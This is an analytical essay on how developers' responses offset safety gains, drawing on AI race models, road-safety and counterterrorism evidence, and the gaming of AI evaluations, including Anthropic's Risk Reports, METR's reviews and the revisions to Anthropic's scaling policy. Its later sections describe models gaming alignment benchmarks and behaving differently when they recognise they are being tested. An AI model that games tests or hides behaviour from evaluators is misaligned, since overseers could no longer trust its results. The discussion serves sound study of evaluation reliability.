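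Firms that race move at speed 1. Firms that pace move along the threshold at speed g. If both race, they advance faster by 1 − g, and their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When λ is smaller than this, racing pays even if the rival races too, and permanent pacing can't last. A firm that slows down while its rival goes on racing gives up more, (1 − g)α, because it no longer gets the benefit of its own progress and the rival's progress still hurts it. This produces three regimes:

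| Hazard (λ) | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| below (1 − g)(α − β) | racing only |
| between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | racing or pacing |
| above (1 − g)α | pacing, with permanent racing ruled out |

These cutoffs apply directly when the hazard is constant above the threshold. When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, λ is the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable.

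Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and the hazard is constant at 0.45. If safety advances at a speed of 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the firms can only race. Raising the speed to 0.6 lowers the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8, and pacing becomes possible. At 0.8 the cutoffs are 0.2 and 0.4, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research favours pacing because firms that stay at the threshold can grow faster, so they give up less by staying there.

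In the middle regime, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring this about alone. One way to sustain mutual pacing is for each firm to pace as long as the other does and to race forever if the other races. This works less well when firms can hide their progress, because one can build a lead before its rival finds out.

The models disagree about how developers respond partly because they describe safety differently. In Gan's model, knowledge removes a percentage of the remaining hazard, so better research reduces the benefit of further delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard vanishes below the threshold, and firms give up less by staying there when research is better. Firms' options also differ between the models. Gan's labs each choose one research share for the whole takeoff period, so no lab can hold back on condition that the others do.

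Fudenberg and Koh's game is closer to how real developers behave, since they watch each other and revise their plans. But Gan's gradual decline is more believable than a threshold, because nobody knows of a level below which advanced AI carries no risk. The hopeful result also weakens if the hazard above the threshold is gradual. If the hazard starts at zero and rises slowly enough as firms move ahead of the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium however close the speed of safety research comes to the firms' maximum speed.

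In the middle regime, it is hard to tell what a little more safety research achieves. In the worked case, firms that race have a 36% chance of disaster in the first unit of time and 89% over the first five. Raising the safety speed from 0.5 to 0.6 doesn't change these figures if the firms go on racing, because the hazard is 0.45 at any distance above the threshold. If they switch to pacing, the risk falls to zero. The fixed-behaviour estimate of the reduction in risk is zero, so the offset share, which divides by that estimate, is undefined.

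Averaging over the two outcomes requires a probability that the firms will switch, which the theory doesn't provide. A funder who puts that probability at 10% should value the research ten times as highly as one who puts it at 1%. The size of the step also matters, because going from 0.4 to 0.5 leaves the firms racing and the risk unchanged, although repeating that step would make pacing possible. If an agreement or a law finally moves the firms from racing to pacing, the credit belongs to both that measure and the safety research, because neither would have achieved anything alone.

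The effect also depends on whether safety research speeds up permanently or makes a single leap. A leap raises the threshold once but leaves g unchanged, so the regime stays the same. Racing firms are safe until they overtake the threshold again. Pacing firms advance quickly to the new threshold and then resume their earlier pace, so the whole leap goes into capability and their risk stays at zero.

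### When only cautious developers adopt a safeguard

So far every developer has benefited from the same safety research. The forum post *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that the benefit will be uneven. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) In its account, without regulation, cautious labs adopt costly new safeguards and reckless ones don't, so the cautious labs slow down and the reckless ones pull ahead. Their lead grows because better models attract investment and speed up research, and in the end a reckless lab builds the most powerful AI.

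On this argument, when regulation is weak, strong safety research is worse than weak safety research, because with weak research the cautious labs can at least stay competitive. The best case combines strong research with rules that bind everybody. The post recommends moving money and careers towards policy work.

The post's weakest premise, by its own account, is that safer labs develop more slowly. This may not hold, because safer labs might attract customers who worry about data leaks, or avoid accidents that force a reckless rival to start again. The premise also depends on the kind of safeguard. Claude Fable 5's classifiers let a cautious company release a model it had been withholding, so they probably helped it compete. Research that makes existing safeguards less burdensome also reduces the disadvantage of using them, like the discovery that halved the burden of precautions in Armstrong's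 race. The argument is most convincing for research that shows a burdensome new precaution is needed.

Gan partly tests this by modelling what happens when one lab slows down alone. If that lab cuts its research share to the level the common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. Milder restraint by one lab achieves 28–30% of the reduction from the corresponding rule. So in this model a lone cautious lab lowers the risk, but by much less than a common rule would.

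This doesn't settle the matter, because in Gan's model a lab that falls behind keeps the same supply of computing power as its rivals. According to the post, investors would probably abandon that lab. The rivals' response also depends on the size of the prize. Near the starting point, they slow down if the prize is large compared with what each lab is worth anyway, and speed up if it is small. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between the two.

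If cautious labs are at a disadvantage, a government or a donor could subsidise them. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this with labs that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Much depends on θ, the percentage by which the odds of avoiding a disaster fall when performance rises by 1% and the lab doesn't spend more on safety.

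Cheaper computing power for everyone makes two identical labs safer if θ is low and more dangerous if θ is high. The dividing line is θ = 1 if safety and performance benefit equally from extra computing power. Above that line, a lab that expands its safety and performance work in proportion ends up with a less safe system. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a similar reversal in a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on which side of a critical size the market is on.

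A large enough subsidy to one lab can remove almost all of the risk, because the other labs can no longer compete and the subsidised lab can concentrate on safety. Smaller subsidies are less reliable. Jensen and colleagues define a cautious lab as one that believes safety is expensive to achieve. Helping the cautious lab is better than helping its rival if the rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When the two labs' beliefs differ only moderately, helping the cautious one often makes disaster more likely.

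The result can reverse if the cautious lab is instead defined as the one that expects to lose more in a disaster. Subsidising that lab puts pressure on its careless rival, which cuts corners to keep up. Subsidising the careless lab relieves that pressure, and the cautious lab doesn't cut corners much in response. For many values of the inputs, it is therefore better to subsidise the careless lab. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns in numerical solutions at selected values and don't present them as proofs, but the patterns should worry a donor who assumes that backing the more responsible company must help.

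### A race in the laboratory

The uneven-adoption argument and the subsidy results both depend on how competitors behave under pressure. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this behaviour in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology, and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round.

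Playing Safe moved a player one step forward, and playing Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 rather than 1 if the opponent played Safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 if the opponent played Unsafe. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player in front won 100 points, but could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

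The researchers had predicted that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but the groups differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk also didn't predict who played Unsafe. The failed prediction about the maximum may be the most useful result for the offset share, because lowering the maximum from 90% to 60% is a safety gain, and players showed no sign of responding to it by taking more risks.

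The 10% group, which the researchers added later, seems to have played Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation (one caption in the paper reverses the difference). This is consistent with risk compensation, but the increase was far too small to cancel the safety gain. Even a player in the 10% group who chose Unsafe in every round faced only a 10% risk of a setback. In the 60% group, anyone who played Unsafe in more than one round in six faced a higher risk, and Unsafe play was frequent in every group.

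The finding in the paper's title is less secure. It comes from an exploratory analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after their predictions failed. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of switching to Unsafe by about a third. That estimate is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. Among players whose own last choice was Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those in front were more likely to play Unsafe again.

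Imitation has somewhat better support. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were 2.4 times as high after the opponent had done so. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs, since two reckless players will seem to copy each other. In the researchers' preplanned analysis, which allows for such differences, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result just missed statistical significance.

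Each player's setbacks also threatened only that player's own winnings. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys all the labs, and each lab ignores the danger that its speed creates for the others.

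## How large are such responses where they have been measured?

Nobody has measured an offset share for AI safety work. But researchers in road safety, motor racing and counterterrorism can count accidents or attacks before and after a safety measure, and we can usually convert their results into an offset share.

### Safer cars

In the mid to late 1960s the US government made carmakers fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without them if people drove as before. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, Sam Peltzman (1975) compared the actual death rate with his estimate of what it would have been without the rules. He concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths at all, which makes the offset share about 1. His year-by-year figures suggested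 that the rules had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

Peltzman's figure combines risk compensation with a second effect. Drivers took more risks, but the rules also partly replaced safety devices that some buyers would have paid for without any law.

An online economics textbook, LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, shows how full compensation can be rational. Its hypothetical driver has a 50% risk of an accident, set unrealistically high to make the graph readable, and then gets a car that is twice as safe. If the driver's behavior didn't change, the risk would fall to 25%. But with the preferences the textbook assumes, the driver drives twice as intensively and the risk stays at 50%. Trammell's developer also fully offsets the safety gain when k is zero. Other preferences give different results, so theory can't determine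 the size of the response.

Peltzman's data didn't settle the size of the response either. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations and found that they were unstable and omitted important factors. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but much less than the engineering gain. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated his basic model on richer data and found little or none. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview with Chicago Booth Review, Peltzman calls his own study "a primitive piece of work" and says his critics accept the theory and dispute only the size of the response.

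### Deaths outside the car

Seat belts don't protect pedestrians and cyclists, so if belts make people drive less carefully, more pedestrians and cyclists should die. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, tested this with data from all fifty American states and the District of Columbia between 1983 and 1997. States passed their seat-belt laws in different years, so Cohen and Einav could compare states that had just passed one with states that had not.

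People are more likely to wear seat belts where the roads are dangerous, so a simple comparison can make belts appear to increase deaths. In one such comparison, where belt use was 1% higher, deaths inside cars were 0.11% higher and deaths outside cars 0.16% higher. Earlier researchers had taken similar figures as evidence of compensation. To avoid this problem, Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time and counted only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. They found that a 1% rise in belt use reduced deaths inside cars by 0.13%. Deaths outside cars fell by 0.04%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

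The best estimate of risk compensation is thus about zero, but the margin of error is wide. For deaths outside cars, it runs from a fall of 0.28% to a rise of 0.20%. If the true figure were the 0.20% rise, and careless driving increased deaths inside and outside cars by the same percentage, belts would have cut deaths inside cars by 0.33% had driving stayed the same. Riskier driving would have offset 0.20 points of that, making the offset share about 0.6.

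A safety programme may achieve less than forecast because the forecast was wrong, even if nobody changes their behaviour in response. In the same paper, Cohen and Einav estimate that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal government estimated 5,536. They trace the gap to the way the government measured belt use, which it inferred from drivers in fatal crashes instead of from roadside counts. Treating the federal figure as the fixed-behaviour estimate would give an offset share between 0.46 and 0.73, which probably doesn't reflect compensation.

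*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) replicated these results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a car solely because someone is unbelted cut deaths inside cars by 5–9%. Most of the paper's estimates show no effect on deaths outside cars, but three of the four that give populous states more weight show more such deaths after a state moves to this stricter kind of law, as risk compensation would predict.

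### Why slow responses are hard to detect

Drivers may take years to get used to a safer car. Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right shows how slow such adjustments can be, although that change made people more careful. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks and then returned to normal, while road deaths took two years to return to their old level. Anyone who judged the switch as a safety measure by its first month alone would have missed that the improvement was temporary.

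Gradual changes are also hard to distinguish from random variation. About 5,000 people a year died outside cars in Cohen and Einav's data, or roughly 100 per state. A count of that size varies by chance by about 10% from one year to the next, which would hide a response that added 1% a year. Pooling the states helps, but only while some of them have no seat belt law. By the late 1990s every state except New Hampshire had one for adults, so there was almost no comparison group left.

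Cohen and Einav's method would miss some responses. They adjust for anything that changed nationwide in a given year, so they would miss a shift in driving habits that spread across the whole country. They also adjust for speed limits, so they would leave out the effect if legislators raised the limits because belts had made crashes more survivable. And because they measure deaths per mile, they would miss any increase in driving because cars were safer. This last gap matters for AI, where wider deployment is one of the main ways a developer can respond.

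Some evidence suggests that drivers did not slowly compensate for the stricter laws. In one of Anderson and colleagues' analyses, these laws reduced deaths inside cars by about 4.5% in their first year and 8% after four years or more. If drivers had gradually become more reckless, the benefit should have shrunk, unless growing seat belt use hid the effect.

### Racing drivers

Motor racing removes many of these difficulties. In NASCAR, the American stock-car series, drivers race similar cars and all wear the required equipment. Sobel and Nesbit studied how these drivers reacted as the cars became safer in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007). In Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), Sobel describes the study as a test of the same drivers, on the same tracks and in the same weather.

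Building Speed reports that, in data from 1972 to 1993, a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. If that means 2% more accidents, each 10% less likely to injure the driver, injuries fall by 8.2% instead of 10%, an offset share of about 0.2. Five drivers with long careers also had more accidents as their cars got safer, so the increase wasn't just due to reckless newcomers joining the sport.

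In Formula One the response seems to have been much larger. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* covers 1963 to 1973 and finds that safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, so the offset share was about 1. The estimated response was stronger when the analysis looked only at changes in the chance that an accident would kill the driver. That is some reason to expect a larger response to a safeguard that limits the damage from a failure than to one that prevents the failure.

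Both figures count only harm to the drivers. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, treated a major NASCAR safety rule as a natural experiment and found that it led to more accidents on the track and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk. A rule's offset share can therefore be low for the people it protects and much higher for everyone else.

### When the danger moves elsewhere

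Unlike a reckless driver, a terrorist wants to cause harm, and will look for another way if a safety measure blocks the first. Airports in the United States and elsewhere installed metal detectors in January 1973. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) studied the effect using quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model lets the number of each kind of attack depend on recent numbers of the others, and estimates how each changed when a new policy began. They found that after the detectors were installed, aircraft hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges rose.

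An earlier study by the economist William Landes counted only hijackings and found a large drop. According to Bocchino, in *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that other complex attacks had replaced the missing hijackings one for one, so the metal detectors did not change the number of attacks.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention practices, summarises a 2006 review that pooled five studies of airport security. The review found about 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time, which gives an offset share of 1.1 (6.8 divided by 6.25). The combined effect on all attacks was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the true share is above or below 1. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they confirm each other less strongly than studies of separate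 periods would.

Counting attacks may also overstate the benefit of metal detectors. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) notes that terrorists mainly switched to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s. The share of the benefit offset by this switch was therefore probably higher when measured in casualties. The detectors also became less effective between 1978 and 1981, when hijackers used plastic guns and bottles of liquid that they said were flammable.

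Enders concluded that governments do better to target terrorists' money, weapons and recruitment, because that weakens every kind of attack. But this can also provoke more attacks. After the United States bombed Libya in April 1986, attacks on American and British interests jumped for three months and took about a year to return to their previous average.

### A game with two targets

Economists model this displacement as a game in which a defender chooses what to protect, and an attacker sees the defences and then chooses a target. Suppose an attack on target A would cause expected damage of 50 and an attack on B would cause less. The attacker wants to do as much damage as possible and so picks A. The defender then guards A, which cuts the expected damage there to 20. A fixed-behaviour estimate values the guard at 30, but its real value depends on B:

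| Expected damage at B | Target after the defender guards A | Fall in damage | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 30 | 0 |
| 30 | B | 20 | 0.33 |
| 45 | B | 5 | 0.83 |

Protecting A can never be worth more than the difference in damage between A and the next-best target. In the middle row, the defender could have stopped when the damage at A fell to 30. Protection beyond that gains nothing, and the money would do more good at B.

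The offset share can exceed 1 only if the attacker and defender measure damage differently. If they measure it the same way, an attacker who could do more than 50 at B would have gone there in the first place. But if an attack on B gains the attacker only 45 in publicity while the defender loses 60 in lives, guarding A moves the attack to B and raises the defender's loss from 50 to 60, for an offset share of 1.33. Something similar may have happened with kidnapping, which brought terrorists ransom and publicity much as hijacking did, but killed or injured more people.

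### Can an attacker's choice have a fixed probability?

Engineers estimate the risk from a nuclear plant by listing the ways it can fail, giving each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities. Government risk analysts long used the same method, and the US Department of Homeland Security applied it to bioterrorism, with experts supplying probabilities for choices such as which germ terrorists would use. The US National Research Council (2008), in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, objected that terrorists observe defences and choose accordingly. It advised the department to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries and not to base decisions on the assessment until its flaws were corrected.

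Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that even unbiased, well-calibrated experts can mislead a defender, because the attacker may have information that the experts lack. Suppose two buildings each have an independent 50% chance of a broken lock. The defender's experts correctly say that an attack on either building has a 50% chance of success. But an attacker who checks both locks first will find at least one broken 75% of the time, so the experts' figure understates the danger. Brown and Cox recommend defences that work under many different assumptions about what the attacker knows.

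Probabilities remain useful if they can change with the defence. A defender who is unsure what an attacker will do has to express that uncertainty, and can do so by estimating how likely each attack would be under each possible defence. Standard game theory avoids these estimates by calculating the attacker's best move, but that usually requires the defender to know what the attacker wants and believes.

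*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) combines the two approaches. The defender models the attacker's decision, assigns probabilities to the attacker's goals and beliefs, and calculates how likely each attack is in response to each defence. In the two-target game, suppose the damage at B would be 30, but the defender thinks B's value to the attacker is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 50. The attacker chooses A when it is unguarded. Guarding A reduces its value to the attacker to 20, so the attacker switches to B with a probability of 75%. Expected damage falls from 50 to 27.5, and the offset share is 0.25.

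This method's weakness is that its answer depends on the range of 10 to 50, which the defender has to guess. An attacker may also try to predict the defender's reasoning, and the analyst must decide how many layers of this to include. But the guess is visible, so other people can replace it with their own. An analyst who uses a fixed probability of attack is also guessing, because they assume the attacker won't respond.

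### Which of these numbers apply to AI?

The results convert to offset shares as follows:

| Setting | Measure of harm | Approximate offset share |
|---|---|---|
| US car-safety rules (Peltzman) | all road deaths | 1, including safety that buyers would have paid for anyway |
| The same (Crandall and Graham) | road deaths | well below 1 |
| The same (Garbacz) | road deaths | 0, or slightly above |
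| Seat-belt laws (Cohen and Einav) | deaths inside and outside cars | 0, but possibly as high as 0.6 |
| NASCAR (Sobel and Nesbit) | driver injuries | 0.2 |
| Formula One, 1963–73 | driver casualties | 1 |
| Airport metal detectors (five pooled studies) | number of attacks | 1.1, not clearly different from 1 |

An AI company that makes its own systems safer is more like a driver than a terrorist, since it doesn't want a catastrophe. The car and NASCAR results are therefore the better starting point for most technical safety work, and they suggest that the offset share is usually below 1. The metal detector results are a better guide to safeguards against criminals. If one company's model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the attacker can try another model. The safeguard then prevents only the extra damage the attacker could have done with the first model. That extra damage is large when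 the protected model is far ahead of the alternatives, and it shrinks as they catch up. Companies that game safety tests are somewhere in between, because they may want safe systems and still look for the easiest way to pass.

Road-safety researchers average over millions of drivers, so one unusual driver hardly affects the result. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI, and a single decision by one of them could determine the whole response. Even a perfectly measured average from another field would therefore leave a funder very unsure about the next case. A funder should use the table's full range, from 0 to slightly above 1, instead of its midpoint.

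The racing results give little support to the idea that people stop compensating when the stakes are high enough. Formula One drivers risked their lives and still seem to have offset the whole safety gain. Those drivers bore much of the danger themselves, whereas an AI developer imposes most of it on other people, as NASCAR drivers do on their pit crews, and so has less reason to hold back.

Developers can also adapt faster than drivers or terrorists. The switch from hijacking to other attacks appeared over three years, and hijackers took about five years to find ways around the detectors. Anthropic went from withholding a model of the Mythos class to releasing one publicly in less than three months. A response this quick is easier to link to its cause than a slow change in driving habits, but it also erodes the safety gain sooner.

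The biggest obstacle is that every share in the table comes from counting accidents or attacks that happened many times, which can't be done for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Researchers can still record what developers do after a safety improvement, such as how much sooner they release a model or how many more people they let use it. But to calculate an offset share from those changes, researchers also need to know how much risk each one adds. Road-safety researchers can get that figure from death records, but for AI people still have to judge it.

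## Do developers adapt to evaluations, and what is an evaluation then worth?

An evaluation of an AI system lowers risk only if somebody makes a different decision because of it. For example, a developer might repair a model or delay its release, or a regulator might intervene. A test that confirms a model is dangerous adds nothing if the company would have withheld the model anyway, or if everybody ignores the result. The developers whose models are tested have the most reason to respond to an evaluation.

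### From a test result to a fall in risk

Take 100 equally dangerous models that developers would release if nobody tested them. A new test flags 80 of them. It is tempting to credit the test with removing 80% of the risk, but suppose that a flag leads the developer to hold the model back and repair it only half the time. The test then stops 40 models, and the risk falls by 40%:

fall in risk = share of dangerous models flagged × share of flags that stop a release

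Developers then learn what the test checks for, and it flags only 40 of the models. If they still ignore half the flags, the test stops 20 models and the risk falls by 20%. The fixed-behaviour estimate was a 40% fall, so the offset share is 0.5.

That assumes the 40 models that no longer fail are as dangerous as before. Some developers may instead have removed the danger before the test:

| Of the 40 models that stop failing | Dangerous models released | Fall in risk | Offset share |
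|---|---|---|---|
| none are repaired | 80 | 20% | 0.5 |
| half are repaired | 60 | 40% | 0 |
| all are repaired | 40 | 60% | −0.5 |

The test flags 40 models in every row, so nobody can work out the offset share from the test results alone. An evaluator needs another way to find out whether the models became safer.

A pass can also do harm if it persuades a developer to drop other precautions. In the top row, 60 dangerous models pass. If each becomes a third more dangerous because the developer relaxes, the test's benefit disappears. Before developers adapted, only 20 dangerous models passed, and each would have had to become three times as dangerous to cancel the benefit. Gaming therefore makes a test less useful, and much less false reassurance is then enough to make it harmful overall.

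Developers can also change the rule that connects a score to a decision, without changing the models or the scores. If a flag stopped a release only a quarter of the time, the adapted test would lower the risk by 10%.

### Why a published test invites gaming

Moritz Hardt and three colleagues set out the theory of gaming in *Strategic Classification* (2016). In their model, an evaluator announces a rule that decides who passes. The people it applies to then change whatever the rule is based on, as long as the benefit of passing outweighs the burden of the change.

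Suppose the pass mark on a safety test is 70, a pass is worth $10 million to a developer, and raising the score by one point without making the model safer costs $1 million. Every model with an honest score of 60 or more will pass. An evaluator who foresees this can raise the mark to 80, so that only models with honest scores of at least 70 pass, as intended. But a developer whose model honestly scores 75 must now spend $5 million inflating its score. The evaluator also needs to know how much inflating a score costs, because a developer that can do it for half the price will get a model with an honest score of 60 past the new mark.

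A developer will game the test or improve the model, whichever is the cheaper way to raise the score, as Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2019). If real safety work raised the score for $800,000 a point and gaming cost more, even a selfish developer would do the safety work.

An evaluator can also check how a developer got its score. In the 1960s, game theorists began studying such checks for arms-control treaties, using a model called the inspection game. Suppose a developer gains 10 by skipping safety work if nobody checks, and loses 40 if an auditor checks. Each audit lowers the auditor's payoff by 2, and catching skipped work raises it by 20. In equilibrium, the auditor checks 20% of the time, just often enough that the developer gains nothing on average by skipping. The developer skips 10% of the time, and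 at that rate audits break even for the auditor.

If the penalty doubles to 80, the developer still skips 10% of the time, because the auditor responds by checking only 11% of the time. George Tsebelis used this result in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989) to criticise people who estimate the effect of a penalty as if the police would not react to it. Halving the cost of an audit, however, halves the rate of skipping. If the auditor is bound in advance to check 25% of the time, the developer no longer gains by skipping.

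### Crash tests and leaderboards

Carmakers have shown how narrowly companies can respond to a test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research group, began crashing cars into a barrier that struck only the outer quarter of the front on the driver's side. Makers redesigned their cars and the ratings improved. In 2016 the Institute ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only one did well enough for a good rating. In some models the difference was visible, because the makers had strengthened the structure only on the driver's side.

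The makers really had made drivers safer, but anyone who took the rating as a measure of how well the car protected everyone in it would have overestimated the gain. In response, the Institute began rating the passenger's side as well in 2017.

AI companies have gamed Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by having users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The researchers also estimated that training on data from the site could improve a model's results on similar questions by up to 112%. Several of them had an interest in the outcome because they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

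Retries can greatly weaken a safety evaluation even if the developer doesn't train on the test. Suppose a test flags a dangerous model 80% of the time, and a developer may submit four slightly different versions and release any that passes. The chance that the test flags all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%, which alone would account for the fall from 80 to 40 in the example. With 27 versions, the chance is about 0.2%. These figures assume that the versions' results are independent. In practice, versions of one model would tend to pass or fail together, so the actual loss would be smaller.

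### How much do safety evaluations detect?

Nobody has published a comparable count for safety tests. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But it is hard to tell whether the companies' training simply taught the models to game those benchmarks. Even if a company doesn't intend this, training a model on anything that resembles the test can improve the score more than the behaviour.

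Models may also behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. This problem, which crash-test engineers don't face, means that a score can be misleading even when the developer is honest.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company assesses how much danger its models pose. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

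In October's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report's case that misaligned models (ones with aims their developers didn't intend) were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

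So even well-informed reviewers couldn't say whether tests of this kind catch most dangerous models or only a few. The limits on capability that reassured them will also weaken as models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. The terms improved that month. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis.

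Better access didn't produce evidence that everyone could check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators shared their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

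### Changing the rule: Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest record of a developer changing how it responds to test results. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, traces the policy back to September 2023. The first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. If a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. In the terms used above, it promised that every flag would stop a release until the company had dealt with the danger.

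Williams and Freund note that even the first version of the promise let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to any case in which a rival had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic also adjusted the required safeguards as its models approached the thresholds. In May 2025 it activated a stricter set, ASL-3. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in the same month it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the dangers in question didn't call for such protection. That may well be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as it took effect.

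On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and moves many of the stricter safeguards into the recommendations. The main argument for the change is that a developer that pauses alone lets the least careful companies set the pace and loses its ability to do safety research.

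In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added three practical reasons:

- Test results had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies didn't settle the matter, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available.
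- The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little traction at the federal level.
- A single company probably couldn't meet the highest requirements. The research organisation RAND describes the strictest level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

According to Semafor, one executive put the competitive argument more bluntly, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

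Williams and Freund identify another reason, which greatly affects the value of an evaluation. Under the old policy, a company that declared a threshold crossed would face very costly safeguards or even a pause, so it had an incentive not to declare it. The two factors in the calculation therefore tend to move in opposite directions, because the more a flag costs the developer, the more reason it has to find that the model doesn't warrant one, at least while it does its own testing.

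What happened to the threshold for automated research gives some support to this argument. It has changed repeatedly:

| Version | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2025 | a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic |
| February 2026 | a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| July 2026 | models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automation and seems likely to lead to a still greater speed-up |

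The July revision took effect a week before the date of the models that METR later assessed. Anthropic said it had been asked whether the threshold would count as crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, while the overall pace was steady or slowing. It decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement.

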